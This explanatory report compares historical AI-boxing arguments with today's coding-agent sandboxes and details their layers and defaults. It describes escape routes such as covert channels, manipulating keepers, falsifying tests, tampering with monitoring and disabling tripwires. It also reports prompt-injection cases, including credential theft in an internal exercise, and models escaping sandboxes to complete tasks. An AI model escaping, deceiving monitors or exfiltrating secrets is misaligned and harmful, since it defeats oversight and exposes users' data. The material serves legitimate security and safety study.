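# AI boxing arguments and today's agent sandboxes: which objections carry over, and at what capability level

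## What are an AI box and an agent sandbox?

An AI box is a proposed way to confine a very capable, possibly hostile AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, guarded channel. Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) have argued since the 1990s about whether such a box would hold, and their common view is that it would not hold for long. An agent sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by software outside the AI model, on the files, network addresses, credentials and processes that an AI agent's actions can reach. AI boxes remain mostly theoretical, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both ship a sandbox with their coding agents.

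Discussions of AI boxes and agent sandboxes share some terms, so it is easy to apply conclusions about one to the other without checking the assumptions. For example, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the phrase "sandboxing software", although it was written with future human-level and superhuman systems in mind.

### The agent and its commands

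A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, which are ordinary programs that the model can start by writing a request in a fixed format. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes such agents as planning, calling tools, reading untrusted data and acting on the results.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a request to run the tests. A program around the model, called the harness, runs that command and returns the output as text. The model then writes an edit to a file, another command follows, and the loop may repeat many times before the test passes. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agent code on Linux, lists editing files, installing packages, running tests and calling network services among the usual commands.

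The sandbox restricts the model's commands but not its reasoning. If a command would write to a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks it and the model receives an error message. Anthropic states in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the corresponding page for the Codex agent, similarly says that users can rely on enforced limits rather than on the agent's intentions alone.

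The model itself often sits outside the sandbox. When a company hosts the model, the computation happens on that company's servers and only the commands run on the developer's machine, which makes a clean boundary hard to draw. *Kairos* (2026), a design for an enforcement layer around agents, draws one boundary around the model, the tools, the memory and every process the agent starts. It therefore has to count the connection to the model's provider as internal and assume that the provider is not colluding with an attacker. Running the model inside the isolated environment would remove the need for that assumption, but most users of the leading models cannot do so.

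The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs must go through it to open files or network connections. A container is an isolated set of processes that shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the hypervisor is the software that separates it from the host. A program in a container can therefore reach the host through a flaw in the shared kernel, while a program in a virtual machine would normally have to get past the hypervisor too.

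Some sandboxes use neither. In Claude Code's sandbox, the kernel directly enforces the file limits on each command, according to the University of Vermont's advice to its own users. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers. Anthropic recommends a container, or a similar wrapper around the whole program, to users who want everything in a session behind one boundary.

The limits should fit the threat model, which is a description of who or what might cause harm, with what abilities and by what routes. The threat model in *Sandlock* covers a developer's workstation where untrusted code runs often and briefly. The agent has to reach model providers, package registries and documentation, but it should not send files to an attacker's server. It might do so because of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows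 it as an instruction. The agent then uses its usual abilities on the outsider's behalf. An agent can also cause harm without an outsider through a routine mistake, made while it is trying to do its task and not trying to get round its limits.

### The box and its gatekeeper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, published a standard short description of the AI box on a web page in 2002. In its opening dialogue, one speaker proposes keeping an AI in "sealed hardware", with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The person at the other end of the channel is the gatekeeper, who can release the AI. Yudkowsky's AI is "transhuman", by which he means that it thinks faster and better than a human, and its channel is a text-only terminal. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom,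 defines a related proposal, the oracle, as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a community wiki entry, divides the problem into preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing its keepers to let it out. Both parts have counterparts in today's agents. The gatekeeper's counterpart is whoever answers a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. This gatekeeper has less power than Yudkowsky's, because each approval usually covers a command or a network address rather than the agent's general freedom, but has to make decisions far more often. The gatekeeper also no longer has to be human, since OpenAI lets users send eligible requests to a second agent for review.

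"Escape" needs a broader definition for sandboxes than it had in Yudkowsky's game. Under his rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out, and granting it limited internet access does not count as letting it out. An agent escapes a sandbox when it reaches something the sandbox should have kept out of reach. It may do so through a flaw in the isolation software or a misconfiguration that leaves an unintended opening.

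### Lampson's confinement problem

AI boxes and agent sandboxes both trace back to a three-page note, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, in which Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the program that called it. He imagined a customer who gives data to a service that somebody else wrote, as someone today might use a tax calculator. The service can harm the customer by giving wrong answers or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign.

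Lampson listed the routes he could think of. The service could save the data in a file that its owner can read, send the owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also signal to another program by opening and closing files in a pattern, or by varying the load it puts on the machine, which the other program could detect as changes in performance. Lampson sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which pass information through something that nobody intended to carry it.

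Lampson's first rule for confining a program was total isolation, which meant that it could call no other program. This would be sufficient, but he called it "quite impractical" because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system is a call. His second rule, which survives in current products, is that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. OpenAI applies the same principle to Codex, where package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that started them. Only the supervisor, which corresponds roughly to today's kernel, cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

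Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and that the supervisor should enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. He thought this might take a lot of resources, so he offered a less demanding alternative, limiting how much a covert channel can carry and accepting leakage below that limit. He also conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

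AI boxes and agent sandboxes both descend from Lampson's confinement problem. *Confinement*, James Hook's 2007 slides for a university course on computer security, places virtual machines and sandboxes under that problem as methods of isolation. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) begins by defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* defines covert channels in almost exactly Lampson's words, and gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan.

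The problem has changed in two ways since Lampson described it in 1973. First, Lampson's service leaks data to its owner through code that somebody wrote into the program beforehand, whereas a boxed AI is itself the adversary and may work out routes that nobody wrote into it. Prompt injection is an intermediate case, in which an outsider takes the owner's place and the agent can improvise on the outsider's behalf. Second, Lampson set aside unauthorized changes to data as a problem that designers already knew how to solve well enough, but these changes are a large part of the worry when an agent's job is to change files and run programs.

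### Where the two differ

| | AI box | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What it confines | The AI itself, on sealed hardware | The effects of the agent's commands; the model often runs elsewhere |
| What its designers assume the AI wants | Unknown, and possibly to get out | Usually to finish its task, though it may blunder or follow an outsider's instructions |
| Which channels are open | One narrow channel, typically text to a gatekeeper | Working files, programs, approved network addresses, permission prompts |
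| What counts as failure | The AI's release, or influence outside the guarded channel | Access to a file, address, credential or process beyond the limits |
| Whether people can repair a failure | Probably not, if the AI is superintelligent and hostile | Often for damaged files; seldom for leaked secrets |

The row on motives is the most open to dispute. *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) criticizes containment research for assuming that an AI is in a zero-sum contest with everyone else, and cites Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy as an example. That seems unfair, because their paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts from uncertainty about what future systems will want and includes accidents and defects among the dangers. On the sandbox side, *Kairos* treats both the agent and its model as untrusted, and its guarantees are supposed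 to hold whatever the agent does. A file limit works the same way against a hostile program as against a clumsy one, although the motive affects how often and how cleverly the program pushes against the limit.

AI boxes and agent sandboxes differ more in the channels they leave open. OpenAI reports that the network policy for its own use of Codex has an allowlist (a list of permitted addresses) for expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This gives the agent much less access than an ordinary internet connection would, but much more than a text terminal would.

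Whether damage can be repaired depends on what went wrong. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, credits sandboxes with making it possible to diagnose failures and roll back changes. A rollback restores the files in a workspace to an earlier state, but it can't undo the leak of a password that has already left the machine. Lampson's point about silent leaks still applies here, because the password's owner may not know it has leaked.

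The two also differ in how long they have to last. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, presents containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust safety properties, not as a permanent answer. An agent does its daily work inside a sandbox, so the sandbox has to contain the agent in every session for as long as the product is in use.

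### When an objection binds

Which objections to AI boxes also apply to agent sandboxes, and how capable must an agent be to defeat a sandbox of a given strength in the way each objection describes?

The second question needs a stronger term than "apply", so this report uses "bind". An objection binds when the weakness it describes defeats a given sandbox often enough, at realistic effort, that the sandbox no longer gives the assurance claimed for it. For example, the objection that covert channels exist applies to nearly every sandbox, because nearly every computer has one. It may not bind, because a signal in the noise of a cooling fan does no harm if nobody is listening for it, and an agent trying to send data out may have an easier route.

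The risk of an escape depends on how often an agent tries, how often it succeeds, and how many times it runs. If *a* is the chance that an agent tries to go beyond its limits during one run, and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, then the chance of an escape in one run is *a* × *s*. Over *N* independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − *as*)^*N*. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is one in a thousand and *s* is one in ten. A developer who starts a thousand runs a year has roughly a 10% chance of seeing an escape that year, while a company that starts a million runs should expect about a hundred escapes. If the developer's agent tried in every run, making *a* equal to 1, the same thousand runs would also produce about a hundred escapes, even if the sandbox were just as strong and the agent no more skilled.

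When nobody has asked the agent to break out, *a* measures its propensity to try rather than its ability to succeed. Boxing arguments mostly concern the case where *a* is close to 1 and *s* is high. Greater capability should raise *s*, but whether it also raises *a* is an empirical question. An outsider can also raise *a* through prompt injection, without changing the model. The formula also simplifies by assuming that runs are independent. Copies of one model would probably find the same opening, so escapes may cluster, with more years of few or no escapes than the formula predicts and some years with far more escapes.

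What counts as a sandbox failure also depends on what the sandbox is claimed to do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox, claims that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". That claim would be false if a hijacked agent had even one reliable way to send out a secret. A more modest claim, such as that the sandbox prevents most accidental damage to files outside the project, might still hold.

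## Why did early writers expect a boxed superintelligence to get out?

Early writers on superintelligence expected a boxed AI to get out because they assumed that it would be far more capable than its keepers, that it would have reasons to leave, and that it would need to succeed only once. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their work, it has five premises:

1. The AI is far more capable than the people guarding it.
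2. The AI has goals that it could pursue better from outside the box.
3. The box has some opening, because an AI that affects nobody is of no use to anybody.
4. The AI has plenty of time and can make many attempts.
5. Nobody can undo an escape.

The first four premises lead to the prediction that the AI will probably get out sooner or later. The fifth adds the recommendation that people not rely on a box as a lasting safeguard. The table shows what happens to each conclusion if a premise is false.

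| Premise dropped | What falls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is far more capable than its keepers | The prediction, since the keepers can foresee most of what the AI might try | An ordinary security problem, with some escapes through bugs and carelessness |
| Escape would serve the AI's goals | The prediction, as far as deliberate escapes go | Accidents, and escapes that an outsider brings about |
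| The box needs an opening | The prediction, for as long as the box stays sealed | An AI that is safe but useless |
| The AI has time and many attempts | The word "probably" in the prediction | A case for short, supervised tests |
| Nobody can undo an escape | The recommendation, although the prediction stands | Repairs after each escape, as with other software |

The prediction that a boxed AI will escape depends heavily on how many attempts it makes. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an AI has about a 99% chance of getting out at least once in 5,000 attempts, but only about a 1% chance in ten. The odds would be higher for an AI that learns from its failures and lower for one that keeps attacking the same sound defense. The recommendation can hold even if escape is unlikely, because a 1% chance might still be too high if an escape were catastrophic.

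### A prisoner who thinks faster than the guards

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who believed that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and then use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in their house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

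The prisoner in this example is no cleverer than a person, so Vinge's case against physical confinement assumes only what he called "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed. He kept the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years.

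The example has two gaps. It takes the motive for granted, because any human prisoner would want to leave the house. It also treats more time to think as more attempts. The prisoner has to wait for the masters to read and answer each message, so a fast prisoner gets no more replies in one of the masters' days than a slow one. The prisoner could prepare every message with great care, which might be enough, but could not quickly learn how the masters react.

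Vinge also thought that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, and that human competition would then favor the more dangerous ones. The same reasoning supports the premise that a box will have an opening. A keeper who narrows the data link gets less out of the AI than a rival who leaves it wide, so keepers are under pressure to widen it even when everyone knows the risk.

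Yudkowsky thought the weak point was the AI's human keeper. In the dialogue that opens his 2002 page, the speaker who doubts the box admits that it "might work" for "dumber-than-human AI". But the speaker says a transhuman AI would talk its keeper into releasing it, and extra security on the box would make no difference because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky then offered to play the AI himself in a text chat, which became known as the AI-box experiment.

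The concession is brief and comes from a character in a dialogue, but Yudkowsky goes on to defend that character's claim. In effect, it means the argument depends on its first premise. But "dumber" and "smarter" put every skill on a single scale. An AI might be better than nearly all humans at finding flaws in software and worse than most at persuading people, and we can't tell from the concession whether a box would hold it.

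*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* handles this better by matching the AI's abilities to ways out. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy borrow a list of six abilities from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): improving AI, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. An AI that is strong at strategy and hacking might plan an escape through security flaws. One that is also strong at technology research might find surprising side channels, unintended signals such as a computer's power use. One that is strong at social manipulation might manipulate the staff, and with further abilities it could make tempting offers or threats. On this account, the AI only needs to be better than its keepers at whatever the security of its particular box depends on.

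### Why many goals would favor escape

Vinge and Yudkowsky said little about why the AI would want to leave. Stephen Omohundro (2008) supplied a reason in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that even a system with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless its designers take care. In his view, sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted", including tendencies to improve itself, protect itself from harm and acquire resources.

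The AI pursues these things because they help with almost any other goal. Suppose a boxed AI is told to prove a difficult theorem. More computers would help, and most of the world's computers are outside the box. Its keepers can also switch it off, which would end the work. The AI therefore has two reasons to leave, even though it has nothing against its keepers and nobody gave it that goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had speculated about a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the Earth into supercomputers to help it do so.

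In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy describe how an AI with such drives might behave in a laboratory. An unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that performs about as well as a human at most cognitive tasks) would probably be motivated to falsify its tests, tamper with the monitoring and hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware. It might also avoid attention until it was confident that nobody could stop it. They suggest that even if Omohundro was wrong, his account provides a rough upper bound on how hard containment could be.

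Some critics thought Omohundro was wrong. Waser, writing in the same year, held that intelligent behavior tends towards ethics, which would make a very capable system less of a threat. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a similar possibility, drawn from Kant, that a fully rational being would also be moral. He leaned towards Hume's opposite view, that a system of any intelligence can have any values, but he was not certain. If Kant was right, greater intelligence would weaken the motive for a harmful escape.

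Even if Omohundro was right about the drives, they only give an AI a reason to escape, which it would have to weigh against the risks. An AI with a small task it can finish inside the box has little to gain by leaving, and it may lose time or be shut down for trying. The argument is strongest for an AI with large, open-ended goals, and it can't be used to estimate how often any particular system would try to escape.

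### What the oracle proposal assumed

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a narrower proposal, an oracle that only answers questions. They assumed its intelligence would be equal to or greater than a human's. That is a lower starting point than Yudkowsky's transhuman AI, but it still excludes systems less capable than people.

They called physical isolation "reasonably easy" and preferred simple, inert precautions to clever ones. That seems sensible, because an AI can't persuade or reprogram an unplugged cable, while a program that judges whether the AI's output is safe takes its input from the system it is guarding against. They compared the greater difficulty of containing a more formidable AI to that of jailing mafia bosses rather than petty criminals. Even if the walls are equally thick, a boss can bribe or frighten people on either side of them.

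Most of the remaining danger came from the people who read the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on the same proposal, warns that humans are vulnerable to traps and social engineering (tricking people into breaking their own security), and that they might become dependent on the oracle. Dependence complicates the boxing argument because the AI could gain a lot of influence without leaving the box. The paper still concludes that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", and that their builders can add many layers of precaution.

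In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy agree that a laboratory can disconnect an AI from the internet, but point out that this doesn't protect the tests, monitoring systems or hardware from tampering. The two papers are compatible. Physical isolation may be easy, and it stops an AI from sending itself anywhere, but if the AI can fake a good test result, its keepers may decide to connect it.

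Bostrom returned to boxing in *Superintelligence*, where he treated it as a supplement to giving the AI acceptable goals. He also suggested tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down if it appears to be behaving dangerously. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy note that an AI with full control over its hardware might bypass or remove them. They propose putting the tripwires behind security boundaries inside the container, where the AI can neither disable them nor learn what they detect. They add that developers might switch off a tripwire after too many false alarms.

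### What a temporary box could achieve

People who defended boxes in this period mostly accepted that a superintelligence would eventually get out. Unlike the pessimists, they thought a box was worth having until then.

Chalmers presented a hopeful version at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an attendee's notes on the talk, he proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds, where it could evolve while humans monitored it. He thought this was the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest, as long as there were no "red pills", meaning actions within the simulation that would let something out.

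In his 2010 article on the idea, he conceded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. The simulation is useful only if someone observes it, and observing it lets information out. Information also must not leak in, because an AI that knows about human psychology could work out how to get its observers to release it. Keeping that knowledge from today's language models looks hopeless, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone puts them in a sandbox.

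In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentaries on his article, Chalmers distinguished human-level AI from "AI+", which is above that level, and "AI++", which is as far above the smartest humans as humans are above mice. He thought AI++ would almost certainly escape a box if it wanted to. He saw some value in boxing AI and AI+, since he considered it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe these systems without giving them control over the outside world.

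He also noted that the keepers could slow the simulation's clock while they worked on other systems. This partly answers Vinge, whose prisoner has years to plan only because the masters let it run a million times faster than they do. But a slowed AI would get less work done, which brings back Vinge's point about competition.

Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's idea as a computer security problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure box that partly relies on restricting what the AI can say. He claimed only that it "might delay" the harm while humanity benefited from the superintelligence. In a later essay on containment, he called secure long-term confinement unlikely, and Yampolskiy (2022) argued that no method can fully control advanced AI.

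He nevertheless wanted the AI to stay in the box forever, even if there was reason to think it was benign. Chalmers doubted this, replying that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later and that it would be better if the first one were benign. Chalmers seems to have the stronger case if confinement is only temporary, because the keepers then need a plan for when it ends.

Testing the AI is one obvious use for that time, but it carries its own risk. *The AGI Containment Problem* argues that prudent teams will test an AGI thoroughly before using it, and that the testing may itself be unsafe if the AGI is at least as intelligent as a human. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the same three researchers therefore match containment to the situation, in three grades:

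- Light containment is cheap and convenient enough for researchers who do not expect to produce an AGI. It includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes.
- Medium containment adds modest costs, such as special hardware, outside supervisors who practice with drills, or measures that stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
- Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and has to come with strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing could get round it. One example is to run the AI as an encrypted computation.

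Today's agent sandboxes are mostly light containment by this classification. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought light containment was unlikely to hold a superintelligent AGI but would be useful against less powerful ones. They also expected competition to keep people from using heavy containment, since anyone who did would fall behind.

Their main practical advice was to combine several different kinds of barrier, so that one flaw should not open all of them. They had looked up the major virtualization and sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws, and every product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. If an alarm sounds when the AI gets through the first barrier, the keepers can shut it down, and it loses its progress. This weakens the premise about time and attempts, because having many tries helps an AI much less if it has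 to start again after every failure.

Later defenders of boxing continued to propose layered defenses. Alexey Turchin (2021) modeled his ideal box on nuclear power plant safety engineering, with several levels of defense that begin with a fail-safe design and limits on the AI's capabilities. He acknowledged that boxing has a reputation as a low-quality solution, but argued that it could still stop some treacherous AIs if people combined it with other measures.

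None of these replies does much to weaken the last premise. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy accepted it for many of the scenarios they considered, in which a hostile or badly flawed AI does immense damage once it is out and nobody gets a second chance. They gave this as a reason to start work on containers decades early, so that many independent experts would have time to look for mistakes.

### Four objections to a box

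The boxing argument contains four independent objections. The software objection is that the programs enforcing the isolation have flaws, and that a capable enough AI will find one. The AI would need hacking skill and some reason to use it, but no ability to persuade. The people objection is that somebody has the power to open the box, and the AI can get that person to do so. Yudkowsky had superhuman persuasion in mind, although much less might work on a busy or careless keeper.

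The openings objection is that any channel wide enough to be useful will also carry things the keepers did not intend. It depends least on how intelligent the AI is, since Lampson raised it in 1973 about ordinary programs. The proof objection is that nobody can show in advance that a box will hold, and one version draws on computability theory, the study of what programs can compute in principle. Without a proof, a good record in tests and in use may be enough assurance if people can recover from an escape, but they cannot rely on trial and error if a single escape would be irreversible.

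## How does an agent sandbox work, and what is it built to stop?

An agent sandbox uses layers that limit which files a command can change and which servers it can contact, and that can keep passwords and keys out of its reach. Companies that make coding agents built their sandboxes mainly to contain mistakes and prompt injection, and to spare users from approving so many actions that they stop paying attention. They focus much less on the hostile, scheming AI of the boxing debate.

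### What the makers want to stop

Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model and attacks from outside. Misuse includes carelessness, such as telling the agent to run a destructive command the user doesn't understand. Misbehavior means any harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic expects weaker models to misread situations more often, and stronger ones to make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions. It reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, so a model can escape without having freedom as a goal.

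Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, faces similar risks. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that a mistaken agent can delete databases, ship broken code or leak secrets. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* puts more weight on outside attackers. It identifies the primary threat as indirect prompt injection, for example through a code repository. The agent usually has the same permissions as its user, so the attacker gets those too.

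Training a model to resist injected instructions helps but isn't enough. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions could not catch the theft, because the instructions did come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented it.

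The makers' other concern is approval fatigue. Users who must approve every command soon click "yes" without reading, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts. A sandbox lets the agent work without asking as long as it stays inside the limits. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, while Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures are self-reported, and neither company describes the users or tasks behind them. They also measure only interruptions, not how much harm the sandboxes prevented.

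Some design choices make sense only if the agent is basically cooperative. Cursor's agent used to keep retrying blocked commands, so the company began telling it which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, recommending that it ask for more access. Claude Code likewise gives the model the name of any server the sandbox blocked. This information helps a cooperative agent finish its task within the rules, but it would also help a hostile agent decide what to try next.

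Anthropic designed the virtual machine around Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, partly in case Claude acts misaligned, pursuing something its makers did not intend. Claude could still damage the folder the user shared with it, but the virtual machine should keep it away from the rest of the computer.

### The layers of a sandbox

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor limit file access with Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that runs a command under a list of permitted operations. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command a restricted view of the computer's files, and Cursor mainly uses a kernel feature called Landlock. In each case, the same limits apply to any program the command starts.

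A sandbox also has to protect certain files inside the project. Git, which most developers use to track changes to their code, can run scripts called hooks whenever someone saves a new version. If an agent could write a hook, the developer's next save might run the agent's code outside the sandbox. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* therefore lists Git hooks, editor settings and most of Cursor's own configuration files as permanently write-protected. Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, because those changes could loosen the sandbox's limits.

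**Network limits.** A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to other servers. The proxy checks the requested domain against an allowlist, and Claude Code asks for approval if the domain is new. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check a message's stated destination but not its contents. Cursor's sandbox also blocks private network addresses by default, which helps keep an agent away from a company's internal machines.

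**Credentials.** The safest way to protect a password or access key is to keep it out of the sandbox. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available only during a setup phase, and the system removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code on the web uses a proxy so that the agent never sees the real GitHub token. To upload code, the agent sends the proxy a limited credential. The proxy checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within a project) and then adds the real token.

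**Resource limits.** A program stuck in a loop can freeze a computer by using up its memory or processor time. Anthropic describes Claude Code's local sandbox as having two layers, one for files and one for the network, so anyone who also wants to cap memory or processor use would normally run the agent in a container or virtual machine. Cloud environments are also limited in time, because Anthropic shuts them down when the session ends.

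**Logs.** Logs help people work out what happened, but they can't block an action. OpenAI (2026) says that when a monitoring program flags something unusual, an AI system uses Codex logs to examine the user's original request, the agent's actions and any approvals. OpenAI's security team then uses that analysis to decide whether the activity was normal behavior, an honest mistake or a real threat. For ordinary users, Codex exports these logs only if they turn the feature on.

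Logs are less useful when a leak looks like normal work. Anthropic warns that if a hijacked agent sends data out through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

### Why file and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits file access but leaves the network open, a hijacked agent could read a private key from the user's home folder and send it to an attacker. The usual file rules restrict writing much more than reading, and the agent would not have to change any file outside the project.

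If the sandbox limits the network but leaves files open, the agent can't contact the attacker directly, but it can change a file that another program will later run, or edit the sandbox's own settings. When that program runs or the sandbox next starts, the agent's code may have network access. Anthropic lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits, but recommends this only for work that users trust not to expand its own access. A project's own settings can't turn off the file limits, since otherwise a downloaded project could remove the protection against itself.

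Smaller exceptions can cause the same problem. Letting an agent write to a folder of installed programs can undermine the network limits, and letting it contact a large public website can expose every secret it can read.

### A package with a malicious install script

Suppose an agent in Claude Code, with the sandbox turned on, runs the usual command to install a software package. Like many packages, this one includes a script that runs automatically during installation. The script tries to change `.bashrc`, a file whose commands run when the user opens a terminal, and then to contact an unknown server.

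1. The install command tries to reach the package registry, the public site that hosts the package. Claude Code approves no domains in advance, so it asks the developer, who agrees.
2. The package manager saves the package in the project folder and starts the script. The sandbox allows this, and the script is now under the same limits as the install command.
3. The script tries to write to `.bashrc`. The file is outside the project, so the operating system refuses.
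4. The script tries to contact the unknown server. The proxy doesn't find the server on the allowlist, Claude Code asks the developer again, and the developer refuses.
5. The script changes some of the project's source code. The sandbox allows this, because changing source code is what the agent is there to do.

The fourth step depends on the developer's answer. If the developer agrees to the connection, the script can send out anything it can read, which by default includes many credential files. If the blocked write makes the installation fail, the agent may also ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and approving that request would remove both protections.

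The fifth step is harder to fix. The script could delete the developer's work or hide harmful code in it. The installed package could also do damage later, when the developer runs the finished program outside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that any form of isolation that leaves the project folder writable also allows the code in it to be modified. The developer still has to review the changes before running or publishing them, and should keep a copy of the project somewhere the agent can't reach.

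The outcome would be different in Codex, which keeps the network off by default. If developers turn it on in the settings to install packages, commands get unrestricted outbound access unless they also turn on a separate domain filter. Without that filter, the script could contact its server, but it still couldn't change `.bashrc`.

### What three products do by default

The table compares the local versions of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, based on their makers' documentation. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes several settings, and the table uses the recommended one, Auto-review.

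| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it |
| Where can commands write? | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | The project and temporary folders, but not Git's data | The project and temporary folders, except protected files |
| Can they read secret files? | Yes, unless the user blocks them | Yes, unless the user blocks them | Yes, unless the user limits reading to the project |
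| What can they reach online? | Nothing until the user approves a domain | Nothing | A built-in list of package registries, code hosts and other sites |
| What happens when a command needs more access? | The agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox | Codex asks the user | A second AI model reviews it |

Claude Code's sandbox is the easiest to end up without. It is off by default, and on Windows it works only if the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless an administrator has set it to refuse to start. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, the kind typed into a terminal. The model's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool, as the University of Vermont points out to its users.

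Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. It also protects the whole `.git` folder, which holds a project's history, whereas Cursor protects only the parts that could run code or change how Git behaves. Codex's main gaps are secrets the agent can read and connections to outside services. Codex always asks before a connected tool takes an action that the tool labels as destructive, so a mislabeled action might get past this check.

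Cursor's built-in list lets an agent install common packages without asking, but it also leaves many more sites open. Cursor's reviewing model also judges web requests and connected tools, which don't run in the sandbox, and Cursor warns that this model can make mistakes. When Haugland described the sandbox in February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in it. Cursor made Auto-review the recommended default in May, so the share may have risen since.

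Other makers have begun to turn sandboxes on by default. Zed, another code editor, does this for its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools. Its default sandbox blocks network access and prevents writing outside the project or to Git's data.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes in the table above are all process sandboxes, which limit programs running directly on the user's computer. A user who wants more separation can put the agent in a container or a virtual machine.

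| | Process sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Its own |
| Files | The host's real files, with rules about access | Its own, plus any host folders the user shares | Its own, plus any host folders the user shares |
| Installed programs | The host's | Its own | Its own |
| Cost | Very little delay | Some setup and start-up time | The most memory and start-up time |

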